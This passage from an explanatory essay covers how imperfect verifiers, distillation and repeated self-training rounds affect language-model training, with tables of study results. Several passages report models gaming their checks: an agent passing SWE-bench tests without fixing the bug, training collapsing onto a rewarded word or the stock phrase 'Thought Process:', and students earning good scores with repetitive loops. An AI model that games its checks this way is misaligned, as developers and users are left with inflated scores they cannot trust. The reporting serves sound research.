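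Uncertainty is also an imperfect measure of ability, since a model can become confident in a wrong answer. Accuracy did rise, though. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini went from 30% to 45% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but it had trained on them.

Sun and colleagues also tried raising the limit with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. On the competition problems, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 60%, its answers added 1.2 points to Phi-4-mini's final accuracy and 3.4 to Llama-3.2-3B's. On easier school problems, the answers made little difference. The two models had already reached almost 89% on their own, close to DeepSeek-V3's 91%.

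### Reliability by field

Proof checkers come closest to the certainty of a Go result. In Lean, a language for writing formal mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks that a proof establishes its stated theorem, but it can't check whether the theorem expresses what the mathematician meant. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that reported 4,833 flaws in five Lean benchmarks, including statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove. One system translates ordinary answers into Lean and then tries to prove them, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct.

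When a problem has a known answer, a program can check the model's final answer against it. These rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct ones because of differences in notation. They accepted 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% in general science. Small choices in setup also have a large effect. In one audit, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same mathematically equivalent answers.

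Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs, more often err in the other direction, by passing incorrect code. SWE-bench is a set of real bug reports from open-source software. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) repeats an earlier finding that on 5.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench's "Verified" subset, an AI agent could pass the tests without fixing the bug. Gupta and Joshi report that an attacker searching for wrong patches that would pass succeeded on 28.5% of a sample of tasks from the same subset. Reinforcement learning is closer to the attacker's search, because it strengthens whatever passes.

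The cycle also needs a large supply of new tests, and models are not yet reliable at writing them. In the same audit, 62% of the tests that a model wrote to repair the weak tests wrongly rejected the known correct patch.

Language models can judge almost anything, but they tend to be too lenient. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes rules that reject correct solutions and model judges that credit wrong ones. The error rates below come from studies that Gupta and Joshi survey. The last two columns apply the formula, adjusted for the correct answers that each verifier rejects.

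| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Correct share of accepted answers, p = 0.1 | Same, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker with reference answers, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 100% | 100% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 77% | 23% |
| Original unit tests of MBPP, a set of short programming tasks | about 8% | not measured, assumed 0% | 58% | 11% |
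| Language model as judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 22% | 2% |

The MBPP figure is adjusted because about half of the programs that seemed to be wrongly accepted were actually correct. The studies used different problems, and the table applies each verifier's error rates unchanged to hard problems, which probably understates the model judge's errors. Even so, the strict scoring model produces much cleaner data than the lenient judge, despite rejecting more than twice as many correct answers. A developer can replace rejected correct answers by generating more attempts, but has no easy way to find the wrong answers that were accepted.

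Reinforcement learning tolerates random errors better than simple filtering does, because it compares attempts at the same problem. The strength of its training signal is roughly 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. That gives 0.59 for the scoring model and 0.50 for the judge, so they are much closer than they appear in the table. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 when researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct.

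Errors that a model can learn to trigger do far more damage. When researchers made a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly reward answers containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Ordinary model judges have similar weaknesses. Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols and stock opening phrases without a solution 81% of the time on average, compared with 15% for GPT-4o and 6% for OpenAI's o1. In one training run with such a judge, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

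### Can models judge open-ended work?

*AI 2027* assumes that models become good enough at judging subjective work to extend the cycle beyond mathematics and coding. Studies of exam marking offer some support. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh, 2026) compared models with two human graders on a university computer-vision exam taken by 570 students. The best model's marks differed from the human marks by 1.64 points out of 35 on average, while the two humans differed from each other by 2.61. But a short instruction to be a "strict grader" made 14 of 17 open models unusable, with average errors of at least 8 points. Training five small models on about 3,900 graded answers largely fixed this.

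Results in other subjects are less consistent. *GradeLegal* (2026) measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5's agreement with expert graders reached 0.911 on German public-law exams, about the same as agreement between experts, but only 0.599 on criminal law. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), OpenAI's older o3-mini agreed with a graduate teaching assistant on every submission for one part of a proof assignment, but on only a third of submissions for another part, where two human assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time.

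The weakest results are for essays. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that models ranked answers to structured physics questions much as human markers did, but their rankings of essays had no detectable relation to the human ones. Showing the models sample essays with marks brought their average scores closer to the human scores, but they still couldn't distinguish better essays from worse ones. Human markers also agreed poorly with each other on these essays, so part of the difficulty may be the lack of a stable standard to learn.

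Models seem to judge well when an expert has already worked out what a good answer looks like. GPT-5 had a sample solution and a grading rubric for the law exams. *SoK* (2026), a review of automated grading in law, identifies a task-specific rubric as the strongest way to improve agreement with human graders. A cycle that aims to go beyond existing human work will often lack a sample solution, and a person or model would have to write a rubric for work that nobody yet knows how to do. In medical training, models trained with rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on a health benchmark, compared with 35.9 for models trained with better-informed rubrics.

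OpenAI faced this problem with *GDPval* (2025), its test of professional work such as reports and presentations. The test's main measure is direct comparison by human experts, and OpenAI describes its automated grader as experimental. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* quotes the researchers as saying they don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

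Agreement on a fixed set of exam scripts is also weak evidence of what happens when a model is trained to score well with the judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a test of this with medical rubrics. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't actually meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, that share didn't rise, which supports the idea that better models can supervise this kind of training. Yet when other judges compared the answers without the rubric, they still preferred the untrained model's on 78% of prompts. The strong judge had applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric left out much of what made an answer good.

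## Distilling a large model into a compact one

After a developer has used a lot of computation to produce a set of good answers, the next step is distillation. This step stalled in AlphaGo Zero. Developers of language models often make distillation even harder by using a compact student, which has less computation available per token than its teacher.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name and its standard loss. They observed that a trained classifier gives some probability to every wrong answer, and that these probabilities contain useful information. A network classifying a photograph of a BMW might give "garbage truck" a tiny probability that is still many times larger than the one it gives "carrot". A student that learns all the probabilities also learns which things resemble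 each other, information that the label "BMW" alone does not contain.

The network computes a raw score z_i for each possible answer i, then converts the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

The temperature T is normally 1. Raw scores of 5, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6% at T = 1, but 52%, 29% and 19% at T = 5. Raising the temperature makes the small probabilities large enough to affect training. If p_i and q_i are the teacher's and student's probabilities at the raised temperature, and c is the correct answer, the loss is

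w T² × (−Σ_i p_i log q_i) + (1 − w) × (−log q_c, computed at T = 1)

The sum pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, as in AlphaGo Zero's loss. The last term rewards the student for the correct answer. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with most of the weight w on the teacher. The factor T² compensates for the weaker training signal at high temperatures.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another run, the smaller network was trained without any 3s. After the researchers adjusted one number that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned to recognise 3s from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to other digits.

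In speech recognition, averaging the predictions of ten networks raised accuracy on short slices of sound from 58.9% to 61.1%. A single network distilled from them reached 60.8%, which is 86% of the gain, and took a tenth of the computation to run.

A language model can learn in the same way, by matching the teacher's probabilities for each next token in a text. This requires access to those probabilities, which companies rarely sell in full. The simplest form of the method also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens.

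### Training on the teacher's written answers

Developers can avoid both requirements by treating the teacher's answers as ordinary training text. The teacher writes solutions, the developer discards the bad ones, and the student learns to predict the rest token by token. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained six smaller models from the open Qwen and Llama families on 800,000 samples made with its reasoning model R1. The company used no reinforcement learning on these students.

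A written answer shows which tokens the teacher chose but not how likely the alternatives were, so each example carries less information than a full set of probabilities. The student also trains only on text the teacher wrote. When it answers a question by itself, a mistake can lead to a situation that the training text didn't cover, and later mistakes can build on the first.

Long answers make this worse. R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of 2024 mathematics competitions. If a student wrote, on average, one token in every 1,000 that its teacher would never write, only about one in 6,600 answers of that length would contain no such slip. Many slips are harmless, and a reasoning model can notice some of its errors and backtrack, but only if it learned how to recover during training.

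### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token of it. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, write the score as

a_t = log p(o_t | s_t) − log q(o_t | s_t)

Here o_t is the token, s_t is the question plus everything the student has written so far, and p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities. If the student gave a token a 40% probability and the teacher gives it 10%, the score is −1.39, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher instead gives it 80%, the score is +0.69, and training makes it more likely.

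The teacher therefore corrects the mistakes that this particular student makes. The feedback is also much denser than in reinforcement learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the teacher scores every token, while a verifier gives one score to a whole attempt. Yu and colleagues list Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the open models that use the method. The method can also combine several models into one. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version with a specialist teacher for each field, in which the student learns from whichever specialist fits the question.

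This loss tends to reduce variety. *Muted Distillation* (2026) calls it "mode-seeking" because the student can settle on some of the teacher's ways of answering and drop the others. If the teacher uses two methods equally often, a student that drops one entirely receives a penalty of only log 2, or about 0.69. Under Hinton's loss, the penalty would grow without limit as the student's probability of using that method approached zero. Losing a method may not lower the student's average score, but it could hurt the next round of the cycle, which depends on finding rare correct answers.

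The problem is worst in the version that needs the least compute. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes versions that compare the two models over the whole vocabulary, over the student's most likely tokens, or only on the token that the student generated. The last version can't teach the student a good token that it almost never generates. Yu and colleagues found that when their teacher gave a token a high probability and their student gave it a low one, the student's median probability was about 0.0002.

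They also found that a student can earn good scores by writing nonsense. During training, the share of answers containing repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48%. After a phrase has appeared many times in a row, both models give a high probability to another repetition, so their predictions look similar. Sixteen repetitions reduced the measured difference between them by a factor of 63. When Yu and colleagues limited the largest penalties and added the teacher's preferred tokens directly, a student badly mismatched with its teacher improved from 6.9% to 20.3% accuracy on mathematics tests.

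### How much survives

In DeepSeek's tests, R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and its 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6%. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so the student kept about nine-tenths of the score with a twentieth of the parameters. On the easier MATH-500, R1 scored 97.3% and the 32-billion-parameter student scored 94.3%. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9% on AIME 2024.

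These tests cover mathematics, science and programming. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), by the Qwen models' developers, includes R1 and its student in a wider set of comparisons. It also gives results for Qwen's own students, which were trained first on written answers and then by on-policy distillation. One of these students, Qwen3-14B, learned from either Qwen3-32B or a 235-billion-parameter model.

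| Test | R1 | R1's 32B student | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 81.4 | 79.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.0 | 49.6 | 72.9 | 70.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 64.3 | 54.5 | 65.7 | 63.5 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 92.3 | 60.8 | 93.8 | 91.7 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 85.5 | 55.0 | 81.0 | 80.3 |
| Multi-IF (instructions in eight languages) | 67.7 | 31.3 | 73.0 | 74.8 |

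R1's student is much further behind R1 in writing and following instructions than DeepSeek's tests suggest. It also scored 20 points below R1 on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after R1's training. R1 scored 10 points lower on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, while the student scored 23 points lower. The student may therefore have done well on the older problems partly because its training data included them or similar ones.

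Qwen3-14B scores within about three points of Qwen3-32B on every row and beats it on the last. On-policy distillation may explain some of this, but the student is also nearly half the size of that teacher and belongs to the same family, so the comparison can't isolate the method's effect. Qwen3-14B trails the 235-billion-parameter model by 11 points on AIME 2025.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

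All these students had already been through pretraining before they learned from a teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, used distillation for pretraining itself, with Apple models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens. They measured cross-entropy, the average of −log of the probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next, so lower is better. Their formula for the student's cross-entropy has the form

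L_S = L_T + m × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

where L_T is the teacher's cross-entropy, N is the number of parameters in the student, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A, B, α, β and γ are fitted constants. The multiplier m measures how hard the teacher is to imitate. It rises as the teacher improves, and it also depends on how well the student could have done without a teacher. The size of the teacher and the amount of text it trained on affect the student only through L_T.

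A better teacher therefore lowers L_T but also raises m. Beyond some point the rise in m outweighs the fall in L_T, and a stronger teacher makes a worse student. Busbridge and colleagues attribute this "capacity gap" to a difference in how well the two models can learn; a difference in size is only one example. If the same pattern holds for reasoning, a cycle that keeps improving the teacher while the student stays the same size will eventually make the student worse, unless the developer enlarges the student or returns to an earlier teacher.

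Distillation beats ordinary pretraining when the teacher already exists or has other uses and the student's training budget is below a threshold. This threshold rises with the student's size. Above it, ordinary pretraining catches up because the original text doesn't contain a teacher's errors. If the developer has to train a teacher for only one student, ordinary pretraining is better at any budget.

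Training a seven-billion-parameter teacher and distilling it into a one-billion-parameter student can take roughly 13 times as much computation as training the student alone. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and running a model takes about two. Training the student on 100 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^20 operations. Having the teacher score those tokens takes another 1.4 × 10^21, and training the teacher on 140 billion tokens takes 5.9 × 10^21.

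In the cycle, the developer usually has the teacher already. The comparison also differs because Busbridge and colleagues could always train the student on the same kind of text as the teacher. A developer with amplified answers to hard problems may have no human text of equal quality to use instead.

### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

A developer could skip the teacher and apply reinforcement learning directly to the compact model. DeepSeek tried this with Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of R1's 32-billion-parameter student, for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with the distilled student's 72.6%, and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 57.2%. Their MATH-500 scores were close, at 91.6% for the resulting model and 94.3% for the student.

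The student learned from R1, which DeepSeek had already trained with reinforcement learning, so the two approaches didn't use equal total compute. The result also depends on the quality of the reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two later reinforcement-learning runs on Qwen2.5-32B with a version distilled from R1. The stronger run, DAPO, averaged 93.6% over three tests, and the distilled model averaged 91.4%. The other run averaged 85.1%, possibly because its training questions were too easy. A 32-billion-parameter model can therefore learn more by reinforcement learning than DeepSeek's result suggested.

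Qwen's comparison is more useful for judging how much compute each method needs. Its developers tried both on an eight-billion-parameter model. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, on-policy distillation reached 74.4% on AIME 2024 with 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% with 17,920. The 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* adds that distillation also improved pass@64, so in this case the higher average scores didn't come with a loss of rare correct answers.

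Distillation can spread the teacher's ability to many compact models with little compute, but improving the teacher requires another method. DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning on its early 7- and 16-billion-parameter models brought no meaningful gains on AIME, whereas much larger models improved substantially. It concluded that distillation is economical but that going "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. This favours a cycle that runs the compute-intensive search and training on a large model and then distils the result.

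### Can a student surpass its teacher?

A student model can outperform its teacher, even when they share an architecture. In *Born Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello and colleagues (2018) trained students with the same architecture as their teachers on image recognition and language modelling, and the students did better. In some experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, students also reached a lower cross-entropy than weaker teachers.

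Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, explain how this can happen without any new information. They study a method that fits a curve to noisy data while penalising roughness. Fitting a second curve to the first curve's predictions smooths them again, and each further round leaves fewer patterns to build the curve from. This removes noise at first, but eventually also removes real structure in the data.

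A simplified example behaves the same way. Suppose the true curve is a smooth pattern of strength 10, and noise in the data adds a rough pattern of strength 12. Each fit keeps 90% of the smooth pattern and 50% of the rough one. The first fit has strengths of 9 and 6, so its squared error is 1² + 6² = 37. The student that learns from it has strengths of 8.1 and 3, and an error of 12.6. The next student's error is 9.6. After that, the error from lost signal grows faster than the error from noise shrinks, so the total rises to 12.4, then 16.9. By the tenth fit it is 42, above the first fit's 37.

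The theorem covers this kind of curve fitting, not language models. It also assumes that each round uses only the previous model's predictions, so it doesn't rule out steady gains in a cycle with a good verifier. But it does show that smoothing alone can produce an improvement in the first round or two.

In *Bootstrapped On-Policy Distillation*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also produced a student language model that beat its teacher. They first trained a model under the guidance of a copy of itself that could see reference solutions. They then used the trained model, without the solutions, to teach a fresh copy of the original. For Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on three mathematics competitions was 18.1% for the original model, 19.6% for the teacher and 24.0% for the fresh student. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 18.7%, 20.2% and 22.0%.

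The later gain is larger than the earlier one for both models, but this doesn't count as the gain ratio above 1 that compounding requires, because the two stages use different procedures and both start from the same model. The 4B student also did slightly worse than the original on one of the three competitions, and the 8B student finished almost exactly where it started in programming. When Wu and colleagues ran the first stage for longer, accuracy on the same competitions peaked at 22% and then fell to 9%, because the teacher stayed fixed while the student changed.

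A student can also outscore its teacher's single attempts by using more computation. With a majority vote over 64 attempts, R1's 32-billion-parameter student scored 83.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.8% for a single attempt by R1. Amplification therefore made up for what distillation had lost, but R1 still scored higher, at 86.7%, when it also used majority voting.

### Cheaper rollouts

A compact model matters in the cycle mainly because it can make more attempts for the same money. Suppose an attempt by a large model costs ten times as much as one by a compact model, and the developer can afford either 10 large-model attempts or 100 compact-model attempts per problem. The pass@k formula gives the chance of solving each problem at least once. The average cost of a correct answer is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success, expressed here as a multiple of the cost of one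 large-model attempt.

| Problem and model | Success per attempt | Solved at least once | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, large model | 0.02 | 18% | 50 |
| Hard, compact model | 0.001 | 10% | 100 |
| Easier, large model | 0.3 | 97% | 3.3 |
| Easier, compact model | 0.1 | over 99.9% | 1 |

Each attempt by the large model costs ten times as much as one by the compact model, so the compact model gives more correct answers for the money whenever its success rate is more than a tenth of the large model's. On the same budget, both models almost always find a solution to the easier problem, but the compact model produces about ten correct answers to the large model's three, which gives the next student model more variety to learn from. On the hard problem, the large model produces correct answers more cheaply.

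An imperfect verifier widens the difference. If it wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect answers, as in the earlier example, about 29% of the large model's accepted answers to the hard problem would be correct, compared with only 2% of the compact model's.

*Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal et al., 2024) compared training data generated by two of Google's Gemma 2 models, one with 9 billion parameters and one with 27 billion. With the same computation, the smaller model could produce three solutions for each one from the larger model. Its data covered more problems and contained more varied solutions, but also more solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Models trained on the smaller model's data generally did better. This is consistent with the difference in size, since a model a third as large needs only a little more than a third of the success rate to produce more correct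 solutions with the same computation. The result may not hold for problems that the smaller model almost never solves.

Generating rollouts, the student's own answers, also takes most of the time in on-policy distillation. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a training step took 868 seconds with one frozen model scoring those answers and 1,043 seconds, only 20% more, with three. A student that generates answers faster is therefore also faster to train.

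Total parameter count can be a poor guide to how much computation distillation saves. R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while its 32-billion-parameter student uses all of them, so the student needs only about 14% less computation per token. A student can save more if it also uses few parameters per token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, another of Qwen's distilled models, uses 3 billion parameters per token, while Qwen's largest model uses 22 billion. It scored 70.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 81.5% for the larger model. With answers of equal length, it would produce about six times as many correct answers for the same computation, though many of them would be repeat solutions to problems that the larger model also solves easily.

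## Repeated rounds of training on answers that can be checked

One round of distillation trains a student on an amplified system's answers. Whether the gains compound depends on what happens when that student starts the next round. This is easiest to measure on questions with known answers, where the verifier seldom accepts a wrong one. In two 2026 experiments that reused the same questions every round, most of the gain came in the first two rounds. A 2025 experiment with very small models got a different result by making the problems slightly harder each round.

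### The common procedure

These experiments use the simplest version of the cycle, in which a model trains on its own successful attempts. Each question comes with a final answer but no worked solution, and an attempt counts as successful if it reaches that answer or, for code, passes the tests.

STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) generates one solution per question by picking the most likely token at every step. ReST-EM (Singh et al., 2023) samples several solutions at random and keeps every correct one. If a model solves a problem on 20% of random attempts, STaR's single solution is probably wrong, and a wrong solution gives it no training example from that problem. Ten random attempts, however, have an 89% chance of including a correct solution.

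In both methods, each round trains the original base model afresh on the latest solutions, because training one model repeatedly on similar text makes it overfit. IRPO, a method from 2024, instead continues from the previous round's model, so the side effects of one round carry over into the next. It pairs each correct solution with an incorrect one and trains the model to favour the correct one.

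People call all of this self-improvement. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) apply the term to any repeated process that runs without continuous human supervision, even one that uses outside verifiers or teacher models, so a gain from "self-improvement" may have come from a teacher. rStar-Math (2025) ran four rounds on mathematics problems, but its first round used data from a much larger model, so its total gain includes the effect of distillation as well as whatever the later rounds added.

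### Gains per round

The scores first published for STaR and ReST-EM belong to older and weaker models. *Better, Faster* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reran both methods on the same newer Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The two tasks were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model first trained on 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek's R1, then practised on several thousand more questions for three rounds.

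Zhong and colleagues' own method, HSIR, adds two steps to ReST-EM. If a failed attempt reached the right answer partway through and then abandoned it, HSIR cuts the attempt off at that point and has the model answer immediately. It also discards correct solutions with unusually repetitive steps. They tested HSIR with ordinary imitation and with IRPO's kind of preference training.

Cao, Sathe and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*, ran four rounds of training on competition problems from the MATH set. Their student, Llama-3.2-3B, writes code, reads the output and tries again, for up to ten turns. Every round of their method, ProD, trains the student towards the same stored solutions from GPT-4.1, a much stronger OpenAI model, so it isn't self-training on checked answers. Only the bad examples change between rounds. The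 student attempts each problem again, and training pushes it away from its latest attempt, more strongly if the attempt was wrong or kept repeating itself without progress.

The Qwen2.5 figures below are averages over the three models and both tasks.

| Method | Model and task | Rounds | Accuracy at start | Gain in each round (points) | Gain ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Qwen2.5, GSM8K and MedQA | 3 | 62.45% | 1.86, 0.75, −0.24 | 0.40, −0.32 |
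| ReST-EM | same | 3 | 62.45% | 4.70, 1.87, 0.71 | 0.40, 0.38 |
| IRPO | same | 3 | 62.45% | 3.98, 1.53, 0.04 | 0.38, 0.03 |
| HSIR, imitation | same | 3 | 62.45% | 6.71, 1.52, 0.65 | 0.23, 0.43 |
| HSIR, preference | same | 3 | 62.45% | 8.41, 1.30, 1.19 | 0.15, 0.92 |
| ProD | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 4 | 55.5% | 3.1, 2.6, 0.9, −1.1 | 0.84, 0.35, −1.2 |

Eleven of the thirteen ratios are below 0.5. If each further round of ReST-EM gained 0.4 times as much as the one before, its total gain would never pass 7.8 points, and it had already gained 7.3 in three rounds. Its ratios are also below 0.5 when gains are measured in halvings of the error rate (0.44 and 0.40) or in right answers per wrong answer (0.48 and 0.41).

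HSIR's ratio of 0.92 and ProD's loss in the fourth round both reflect small changes that could be noise. With about 1,300 test questions per task, chance can easily move each Qwen2.5 average by half a point. It can move a score on ProD's 770-question test by nearly two points.

Gains within a single run can also appear to compound for a while. On MedQA, ReST-EM raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 3.5 points, then 1.2, then 2.7, so the third gain was more than twice the second. But when Zhong and colleagues ran the same combination for five rounds, accuracy rose and then fell, as it did with STaR. HSIR kept improving over the five rounds, but its gains shrank, which Zhong and colleagues took as a sign that self-training has an upper limit.

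Repeating the cycle helped more than extra sampling. Zhong and colleagues also tested RFT, a one-round method similar to ReST-EM, and let it make all 30 attempts per question at once. It scored 67.4%, while ReST-EM scored 67.2% after one round of ten attempts and 69.7% after three such rounds. The improved models were probably finding useful solutions that the original model rarely or never produced.

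Much of the first-round gain seems to depend on R1's 1,000 solutions. When Qwen2.5-3B was first trained on those, one round of ReST-EM raised its MedQA accuracy from 49.0% to 55.2%. When it was first trained on solutions it had written itself, with three of R1's as examples, one round raised its accuracy only from 48.7% to 49.8%. One explanation is that the model learned from R1's solutions a way of reasoning that improved its score only after it had practised on more questions. If so, much of the apparent self-improvement was a delayed effect of distillation. This is one comparison, on one model and one task, but the difference is large.

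Models trained instead on R1's solutions to all the practice questions averaged 70.5%, slightly above three rounds of ReST-EM. With the 7-billion-parameter model, training on R1's solutions gave a higher score on MedQA (74.0% against 65.3%), but ReST-EM did better on school mathematics (90.0% against 87.8%). This makes sense if the model already knew enough mathematics to find good solutions by itself but lacked some of the medical facts, which it could not learn by selecting among its own attempts.

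The models' answers also became shorter. Their average length fell from 1,536 tokens to 1,114 with ReST-EM and to 885 with the preference version of HSIR. Models trained with the latter produced about twice as many correct answers per token as the starting models. Shorter answers can greatly reduce the computation needed for the next round's attempts, even when accuracy has almost stopped rising. They may also explain some of the accuracy gain, because an answer that hit the test's limit of 4,096 tokens before reaching a conclusion counted as wrong.

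ProD's plateau has a more specific explanation. Cao and colleagues measured how closely each of the student's turns repeated an earlier one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average fell from 0.678 to 0.568 after the first round and 0.346 after the second, then stayed there. By then the method had probably fixed most of the fault it was designed to correct. The student was still almost 30 points behind GPT-4.1, which scored 90.4% on the same test.

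### Why the gains shrink

Most of the training data comes from easy problems. If a model solves three problems 90%, 50% and 5% of the time, ten attempts at each will yield on average 9, 5 and 0.5 correct solutions, so the hardest problem supplies only about 3% of the data. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, even the 7-billion-parameter model left more than 500 of the MedQA questions unsolved after ten attempts at each. Later rounds added little new material to ReST-EM's training set, which grew by 14% in the second round and 5% in the third.

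HSIR was partly an attempt to fix this. On MedQA, one round of ReST-EM brought the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 41.6%. Salvaging failed attempts at hard questions raised this to 44.5%, and discarding repetitive solutions as well raised it to 45.3%. But averaged over all models and tasks, HSIR's gains still fell sharply after the first round.

A model also has little left to learn from problems it already solves reliably. If it solves a problem with probability p, discarding the failures makes each correct solution 1/p times as common in the training data as in the model's own output. This selection adds log₂(1/p) bits of information, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.15 when p is 0.9, and 0 when p is 1. A student that imitated the kept solutions perfectly would solve every problem that had at least one correct attempt. After that round, only the problems with no correct attempt would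 be useful for further training, and to solve them the student would have to apply what it had learned from the others. Real students learn imperfectly, which spreads the same improvement over several rounds.

The model's solutions also become less varied. A method that the model uses in 2% of its attempts has an 18% chance of appearing in ten attempts, so for most questions it is missing from the next round's data. The model may later need such a method for a harder problem. Losing these methods would help explain the fall in pass@k that Song and colleagues found when models were retrained on their own selected answers.

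STaR, which keeps at most one solution per question, lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's MedQA accuracy from 38.1% to 36.0% in its first round, while ReST-EM raised it to 41.6%. ReST-EM also had about eight times as much data on average, so variety wasn't the only difference. But RFT gained little from 30 attempts, which suggests that quantity alone doesn't help much. In HSIR, taking seven new answers from each salvaged attempt instead of five made the results worse, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to many solutions sharing the same opening steps.

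Finally, a check on the final answer lets through bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer. This is especially likely with multiple-choice questions, since ten random guesses among four options will include at least one correct answer 94% of the time. HSIR's salvaging may add to the problem. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, the model confuses the option letters while choosing a drug treatment, writes that the answer is perhaps D, and then switches to C. HSIR stops the attempt at D, which is correct, and the confused reasoning becomes a training example.

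Cao and colleagues found a similar problem without any salvaging. They took Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, two students that had already learned from GPT-4.1's solutions, and trained each for one more round on its own correct attempts. Neither student's average accuracy improved on MATH or on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that they answered by searching the web. Both students also repeated themselves more. Llama-3.1-8B's repetition score on MATH rose from 0.638 to 0.766. An attempt that repeats itself for six turns and then happens to reach the right answer will pass the check, and training on it makes repetition more likely.

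### What gets worse while accuracy rises

A developer who tracks only the score on the trained task can miss losses on other tasks. When Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics with IRPO, its accuracy on that task was 91.4%, 92.0% and 91.9% after the three rounds. Over the same rounds, its accuracy on MedQA fell from 52.6% to 48.4% and then 41.3%.

The change in answer format may explain part of that fall. The mathematics task asks for a number, while MedQA asks for the letter of an option, and the test counts an answer as wrong if it can't extract a valid choice. But IRPO also hurt performance when the format stayed the same. When the same model was trained on MedQA itself, it scored 64.3%, 63.2% and 60.6% in successive rounds, ending below its starting score of 62.5%. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions it had not trained on, it scored 23.7%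 after the first round and 22.5% after the third, both slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Wu, Li and Liu found in *Progress or Regress?* (2025) that a model's benchmark scores could improve while its answers became less varied and it got worse at unfamiliar kinds of problem. They called this pattern "self-improvement reversal". The decline on unfamiliar problems matters to the argument for compounding, which depends on gains spreading beyond the tasks that supplied the training data.

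The reversal doesn't always happen. With the preference version of HSIR, the model trained on mathematics stayed at about 53.5% on MedQA, and the one trained on medicine rose from 28.8% to 34.6% on GPQA. HSIR also continued from the previous round's model, so continuing from that model can't be the whole cause of IRPO's losses. Zhong and colleagues credit the more varied solutions that HSIR recovers from hard questions.

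### Problems that get harder each round

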